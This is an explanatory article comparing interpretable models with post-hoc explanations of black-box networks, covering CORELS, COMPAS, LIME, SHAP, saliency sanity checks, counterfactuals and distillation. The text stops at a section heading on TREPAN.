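# Explaining Black-Box Neural Networks After Training or Learning Interpretable Models from Scratch: Accuracy and the Trade-off

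## What are the two strategies, and what is the trade-off between them?

Machine learning builds predictive models from past examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many accurate models carry out so many calculations that nobody can follow how they get from a person's data to a prediction. Someone who needs to understand the predictions can either train the most accurate model available, often a neural network, and explain it afterwards with a separate method, or restrict training to models that people can read. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

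### One parole decision under each strategy

Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a 22-year-old man with two prior offences is likely to be arrested again within two years of release.

If the board uses an interpretable model, meaning one whose form the developers restricted during training so that people can follow how it computes its predictions, it can give the prisoner the model itself. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that the CORELS algorithm produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. The prisoner can see that the rule for ages 21 to 23 applies to him, that one fewer prior offence would have changed the prediction,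 and that nothing else in his file affected it, so he knows what to contest if the file has his record wrong.

If the model is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow its computation, the prisoner gets a risk score and perhaps a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Often this is a feature attribution, which assigns each feature (an item of input, such as age) a number for its share in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the input that would have produced the opposite result. In Rudin's example, a refused borrower learns that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. Other methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs, either for all cases (a global surrogate) or only for cases close to the prisoner's (a local surrogate). The prisoner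 cannot check any of these explanations against the model itself.

### Training, testing and neural networks

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that bring the formula's outputs close to the known outcomes in a set of past cases, called the training set. Data are tabular when the cases are arranged in rows and columns and each column has its own meaning, such as age or income. Tabular data are usually contrasted with images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

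A model can fit its training cases by memorising quirks that don't recur in new cases. Modellers therefore measure accuracy, meaning how often or how closely predictions match true outcomes, on a test set not used in training. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled a 1970s project to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. The team trained the model on five years of records and held back the last two years for testing. The project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

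For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Label noise, the randomness left in the outcome once the input is known, limits how well any model can predict. For example, two prisoners with identical records may fare differently after release, but a model has to give both the same prediction.

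A neural network is a formula built in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives the prediction. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are many steps, and a weight in the middle of the network has no meaning a reader could look up.

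Distillation combines elements of both strategies. A developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher is a network and the student is readable, the developer can keep using the network and treat the student as a global surrogate, or retire the network and use the student for predictions.

### Too complicated, or secret

Rudin uses the term "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret. Large neural networks are the first kind. The standard example of the second is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that courts across the United States use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own judgement, without a learning algorithm. Rudin thinks, based on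 its documentation, that people could read the formula if the company published it.

Secrecy causes practical problems even when the formula is simple. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out. The score can also require more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, about 73% of completed surveys contain at least one mistake. Yet Rudin reports that the three rules above and COMPAS make correct and mistaken predictions at similar rates on the Broward County data.

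Publishing COMPAS would make it readable, whereas a large neural network stays unreadable even when all its weights are published. Outsiders can only approximate a secret model, and the best-known attempt went wrong. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race was a factor in their model, and they concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race over and above age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If the score falls with age along a curve, a linear model misses part of the pattern, and race, which is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, can stand in for the missing part. She does not rule out that COMPAS depends on race; *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls the dependence unclear.

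The dispute depends on the difference between fidelity and faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes the computation the model performs. A surrogate can reproduce nearly every COMPAS score and still use features that COMPAS does not.

### What counts as following a model

"People can follow it" is a loose standard. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton broke it into three properties that a model can have separately.

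Simulatability, the strictest standard, requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The three-rule list easily meets this standard. A deep decision tree is harder to judge because each prediction follows a short path from root to leaf, but the whole tree may have thousands of branches. Lipton suggests that size and path length may need separate standards.

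Decomposability is a weaker requirement, that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive meaning. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, is decomposable because a reader can plot the effect of age or blood pressure. But a GAM with forty features is hardly simulatable. Lipton warns against trusting the parts too readily, even in a linear model. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

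Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who must retrain a model automatically on new data, but it does little to explain to a prisoner why the board refused him.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a long list of rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and those inputs no longer make sense to a reader. Developers of readable models therefore usually aim for sparsity, which means using few features, rules or terms. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by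 Lipton's three properties, and it limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### Where the claim of a trade-off came from

Breiman gave the classic description of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 2001. He graded decision trees, which reach a prediction through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He had once shown a tree about delays in criminal trials to a room of Colorado judges, and one of them immediately saw which district was causing delays. A random forest builds about a hundred trees from the same data, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

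In Breiman's tests, forests cut the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset and from 12.4% to 3.4% on a dataset for recognising letters of the alphabet, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. He called the conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler is better, and advised analysts to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He applied this strategy of explaining afterwards to records of 155 hepatitis patients. His forest had an error of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard linear method. He then scrambled one variable at a time and noted how much the forest's error rose. Two variables stood out, and the logistic regression had ranked neither as important. Breiman concluded that the goal of analysis is accurate information, and that interpretability is only one way to get it.

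However, Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman drew his conclusion from a narrow sample of simple models, namely linear models and trees grown by CART. This 1984 algorithm chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a better tree may have existed than the one it found. Bruce Hoadley, a commentator who had designed credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, contradicted Breiman at the time. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin considers it normal when labels are noisy, because the Rashomon set is then likely to include a simple model. This set contains all models in a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best.

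Fifteen years after Breiman, the claim influenced public research funding. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed applicants a chart of this tension in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The chart places a dozen or so techniques by prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Neither axis has a scale, and the slide is labelled "notional". DARPA used the chart to motivate research, and invited work on readable models as well as on explaining black boxes. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha reprinted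 it as a "notional graph" and wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension.

Rudin, meanwhile, had taken the chart as proof that the belief rested on little evidence. She observed that the chart was not based on data and that it is unclear which algorithms one would run to reproduce it. Comparing a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would hardly be a fair test of interpretability. She also objected to assuming that the dataset is fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing algorithms did.

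These are good reasons to distrust the chart, but they do not show that the trade-off never occurs. Rudin's strongest statements concern data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that image networks can be made somewhat more interpretable without losing accuracy. Researchers still disagree about the trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that expects accuracy to fall as explainability rises and another that finds this uncommon in practice.

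### Three comparisons under one name

Some of the disagreement disappears once each claim names the two models it compares.

| Models compared | What stays fixed | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| The best interpretable model and the best black box | The task and the data | Accuracy lost or gained by choosing a readable model |
| A surrogate and the black box it imitates | The black box | Imperfect fidelity |
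| One model before and after a readability constraint | The kind of model and the data | The price of that constraint |

A hospital choosing which model to buy needs to compare the best black-box model with the best interpretable one. The result depends on how hard someone has searched for the best interpretable model, so comparing Breiman's forests with CART trees does not settle the question.

A hospital that uses a surrogate to explain its existing black box needs to know the surrogate's fidelity, or how often its output matches the black box's. Accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a network is right in 85% of cases and a surrogate matches it in 90%, the surrogate's accuracy on a yes-or-no outcome could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on whether the network is right or wrong in the cases where they differ. Even if the surrogate were more accurate than the network, its output would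 still differ from the network's in 10% of cases. Rudin argues that users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong have no reason to trust any single one.

The price of a constraint is easiest to see in the quantity that CORELS minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much extra error the developer will accept to remove one rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. The penalty can never reduce the lowest achievable error on the training data, because a search without it could have chosen the same short list. It sometimes reduces error on test data, because a shorter list is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

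This explains how Rudin and colleagues can claim both that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models, and that no evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Cutting a list from twenty rules to three may lower accuracy by several points, but the twenty-rule list may still be readable and may predict as well as any network on the same data.

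## How is a trained network explained without changing it?

A post-hoc method studies how the network's output responds to its input without changing the weights. Some methods require only the ability to query the network, so outsiders can use them on a secret model that accepts queries, while others also require access to the weights. Global surrogates come from distillation, while four families of methods are commonly used to explain single predictions: LIME, Shapley values, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Each of these four families measures a different quantity, and much of the criticism concerns users who mistake one quantity for another.

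### LIME: a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as being about atheism, and a user wants to know which words led to that label. LIME takes four steps:

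1. It represents the message as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that stays in and 0 for a deleted word. For an image, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and a 0 greys out the patch.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random sets of words, and records the classifier's output for each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
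4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most K words. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, z is an altered copy, z′ is that copy's list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all copies. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input x, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω(g) is infinite for a model with more than K words, which keeps the explanation short. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first picks K words with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining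 one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, words or patches cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible. Second, if the model curves sharply even close to x, no linear model will fit it there. However, LIME can measure local fidelity, which is how well g matches f on the altered copies.

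Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared this noise with the effect of replacing exact numbers in the data with a few bins. With five or more bins, LIME's attributions changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. The top-ranked features never moved in these tests, so they were much more dependable than the order further down. Using more copies reduces the noise, but the width σ still has to be chosen, and a different width can give a different explanation.

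### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights are rules of thumb, and derived a replacement from game theory. Shapley values were designed to divide a team's winnings among its players. In this setting the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline output. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the output moves when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

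φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the attributions to add up to the prediction. Missingness gives an absent feature an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The number of feature sets doubles with every feature, from 128 for seven features to more than a million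 for twenty, so exact calculation becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples the sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. They named the resulting attributions SHAP values, for Shapley Additive Explanations.

The uniqueness proof does not determine v. A network needs a number for every input, so the software must replace an "absent" feature with something. It can use a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the dataset without regard to the other features (marginal Shapley values), or values drawn to fit the features already present (conditional Shapley values). *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional kind, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, because computing them means running the model on implausible people, such as an 18-year-old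 with thirty years of work experience. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution.

The choice of background population can reverse an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the model g = x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4, for whom a small increase in x₂ lowers the output. The Shapley value of x₂ is the background average of x₂² minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. A person who took the +12 as advice to raise x₂ would lower their own score.

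### AND and OR get the same attribution

Two banks assess a loan applicant who has both a steady income and collateral. One bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both (AND), and the other approves if she has either (OR). The baseline is an applicant with neither, written (0,0), and our applicant is (1,1).

| Features present | AND bank | OR bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
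| Collateral only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can arrive in two orders. At the AND bank, income adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, an average of one half. At the OR bank, it adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, which also averages one half. The same holds for collateral, so both banks' decisions get the attribution (½, ½). Without the collateral, the applicant would keep the loan at the OR bank but lose it at the AND bank, and she cannot learn this from the Shapley values.

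Using a different background gives the two rules different attributions, but the difference doesn't help the applicant much. If the background is all four kinds of applicant in equal proportion, each feature gets 3/8 at the AND bank and 1/8 at the OR bank. The AND values are larger because that bank approves fewer people, so her result is further above the average. LIME does better here if σ is small. The copy with both features deleted then gets almost no weight, and each feature's coefficient approaches 1 under AND and 0 under OR, which matches how much her result would change if she lost that feature alone.

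### The impossibility theorem

The trouble with AND and OR is one case of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

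The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a falling output when it does fall, and specificity is the chance of accepting a rising output when it does rise, each taken for the worst model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

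specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x, while leaving it unchanged near x, can give that average any value. A function that rises at x and another that falls at x can therefore both receive an attribution of zero. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline with some cases outside the neighbourhood of x. It does not cover linear models, for which all the common methods give the right answer.

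A worst-case theorem does not show whether networks trained on real data behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a suitable baseline, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 test cases per dataset. For each feature, they tested whether the attribution could show if a higher value raised the output and if the feature affected the output at all. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 nearby values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, their averaged variant SmoothGrad, and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks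 but failed on others. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image test was severe because it treated single pixels as features, and few users need to know what one pixel does.

One remedy is to query the model directly, changing a feature many times to see whether the output depends on it. With ten features and models whose output changes no faster than their input, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of the models that respond noticeably to the feature, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must vary together.

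*InstaSHAP* (2025) defends SHAP on the grounds that Bilodeau and colleagues ask about a neighbourhood, whereas a SHAP value describes only a single point. A user can instead compute the additive model that corresponds to SHAP, which has a whole curve for each feature, and see whether the curve rises or falls near x. This is a fair answer when features act separately, but when they interact, one curve per feature is not enough. For example, if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the curve for income rises by one half at both the AND bank and the OR bank.

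### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels mattered more. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, meaning how fast the score S for the predicted class changes when one pixel changes slightly. Software can compute the gradient for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the layers. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, often all black, and calculates

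(x − x̄) × ∫ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, with α running from 0 to 1

AND and OR show how gradients differ from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. For inputs between 0 and 1, AND can be written as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. At (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR, so it distinguishes the two rules. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (½, ½) for either rule.

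Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this is unreliable. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception network with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and drew new maps at each stage. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. A map that explains what a network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear. Gradient and GradCAM maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed the same even when the whole network was random.

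Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after many layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled, which a viewer who looks only at brightness would miss. The rank correlation with the original map, signs included, fell to about zero almost at once.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. The team also found that an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map tends to conclude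 that the network used the bird to classify the image.

Later work disputed how strongly failing the test counts against a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object alone. Guided backpropagation did so, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition, and newer methods can pass it. For example, the wavelet-based maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) lose their resemblance to the original as more layers are randomised.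 Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Counterfactual explanations

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that changes the model's decision. A search program therefore looks for the input x′ that minimises a distance d(x, x′) among all inputs for which the decision differs. In the loan example, losing either income or collateral reverses the AND bank's decision, whereas only losing both reverses the OR bank's. The two rules thus have different counterfactuals, even though their Shapley values, which divide credit among features, are identical. The bank can easily check a counterfactual by entering the changed application and seeing what the model does.

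A counterfactual that passes this check can still mislead. Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance function d. Comparing $1,000 less debt with $200 more monthly income requires an exchange rate, which the model does not contain, so someone has to set it. Different rates produce different counterfactuals, all of them true, and a lender could choose the one that suits it. The change may also be impossible, such as becoming five years younger. And because a network's output can rise and fall as an input changes, approval with $1,000 less debt does not guarantee approval with $1,500 less. Developers can forbid changes to fixed features and offer several alternatives, which addresses impossible advice, but someone still has to choose d.

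The search for changes that would alter a prediction is called recourse. Some practitioners try to infer these changes from feature attributions, by increasing the features with positive scores. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this use of SHAP and Integrated Gradients and found that both did little better than guessing. They also cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that any attribution method whose output varies continuously with the input can give wrong recourse near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches abruptly.

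### When methods disagree

Since the methods measure different things, they often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

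The team then measured agreement among six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news articles and one contained images. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed better on which five features mattered most, but any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad's rankings of pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

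Some of this conflict follows from how the methods are defined. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. At the OR bank, the gradient is (0, 0) and Integrated Gradients is (½, ½). Both are correct because slightly reducing either feature changes nothing, and the two features together account for the approval. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that a method has failed.

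Disagreement between explanations causes trouble for users who don't know which quantity they need. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a conflict and had to choose which explanation to rely on, they often preferred a method for its theory or publication date, or because the explanation matched their intuition. The last reason is worrying because people explain models partly to find out where they depart from intuition. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or gave no way of resolving disagreements at work. That figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured fidelity or something similar.

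### Have newer metrics and methods solved the problem?

Such conflicts are hard to settle by measuring which explanation is most faithful, because nobody knows the true attributions for a real network. Existing metrics therefore give only a rough comparison between methods, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out. Most of them remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and record how the output changes. The evaluator has to replace the removed features with something, which is the same difficulty that Shapley values have with absent features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that two popular metrics of this kind, deletion and insertion, rank attribution methods differently depending on the replacement.

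More fundamentally, the metrics test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the named features are removed, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the named features remain, so a smaller fall is better. The explanation "approved because of her steady income" could mean that income was needed or that it was enough. At the AND bank, it gets the best score for comprehensiveness because removing income cancels the approval, but the worst for sufficiency because income alone would not have secured the loan. At the OR bank, the two scores are reversed.

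Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no metric is correct for every purpose, and that evaluators must justify their choice by how people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues show that this proposal adopts one faithfulness criterion, and that the purpose of the notices supports only some of the choices built into it.

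Recent tests of SHAP have had mixed results. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a score for how faithfully SHAP ranks features averaged about 0.62 on California house prices, where random attributions score about zero. Scores were nearer 0.3 on data with eleven correlated chemical measurements. SHAP rankings are therefore informative about these models, but a good ranking does not imply that advice based on the signs of the SHAP values is correct. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces variation between SHAP explanations to three sources of chance: which sets of features the software samples, which background cases it draws, and how training turned out.

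*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are so correlated that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable across equally good models and order every feature at once. Averaging attributions over many models makes the result more stable and gives correlated features equal shares, but it no longer orders the features within a correlated group. A bank that uses only one of those models also still lacks a faithful ranking for it.

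Some newer methods avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by giving up its assumptions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rank the internal parts of language models by training the ranking directly on the task. Their method keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking until the model's output is preserved. The scores are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply. The method leads a public benchmark for locating the parts that cause an output, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is good evidence for the advice to define a task first and optimise for it. But the benchmark concerns parts inside a network, whereas a lender who must explain a decision needs attributions to input features such as income and debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed the methods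 that divide a prediction among input features and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the attributions.

Deliberate deception is another risk. Krishna and colleagues note that earlier research showed developers can build models that make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

### What the methods remain good for

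These results count most against using an attribution to settle one person's case. An engineer looking for faults can work with less reliable explanations, because she can follow up on a suspicious feature by removing it, querying the model again or inspecting the data, and a wrong hint wastes only some of her time. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relies on such an accidental correlation scores well on test data from the same source, but a list of its leading features quickly exposes the problem.

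In the paper that introduced LIME, one demonstration used a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers only partly fixed the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

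## What happens when a network is distilled into a readable model?

LIME fits a new surrogate for every prediction, whereas distillation can train one readable model, the student, to copy a whole network. This appeals to people who believe that accuracy trades off against interpretability. If networks predict better than trees, rule sets and GAMs, a developer can train a network for accuracy and then copy its behaviour into a readable model. This works only if readable models can express a good solution that ordinary training fails to find. The main test is therefore whether the student predicts better than the same kind of model trained directly on the labels.

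### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and its usual loss function. The last layer of a classifying network gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is 1 in normal use, and higher values flatten the probabilities. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten 2 and gives logits of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.01%. At T = 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, so a student can easily pick up that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student minimises

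α T² H(pᵗ, pˢ) + (1 − α) H(y, qˢ)

where H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. The soft targets pᵗ are the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, and pˢ are the student's at the same temperature. The second term compares the student's probabilities at T = 1, written qˢ, with the true label y. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Raising T shrinks the gradient of the soft term by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² cancels this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the soft targets. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to matching the teacher's logits by least squares.

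A label gives only the right answer, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show how the wrong answers compare. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. To test how much such ratios convey, they removed every 3 from a student's training images of handwritten digits, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. After they corrected one parameter, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

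Soft targets can still remove label noise when there are only two classes, and so no wrong answers to compare with each other. If seven of ten prisoners with identical records are arrested again, their labels are seven ones and three zeros, while a good teacher outputs about 0.7 for all ten. In a tree branch that contains only two of them, the teacher's outputs therefore give a more accurate estimate of the rearrest rate than the labels do. This advantage disappears when the teacher is over-confident. As *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out, its soft targets then look like ordinary labels.

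The students in Hinton and colleagues' work were also neural networks. A small network trained on labels made 146 test errors on handwritten digits. When distilled from a large network that made 67 errors, the small network made 74. A readable student has a harder task because its form may not allow it to imitate the teacher at all.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

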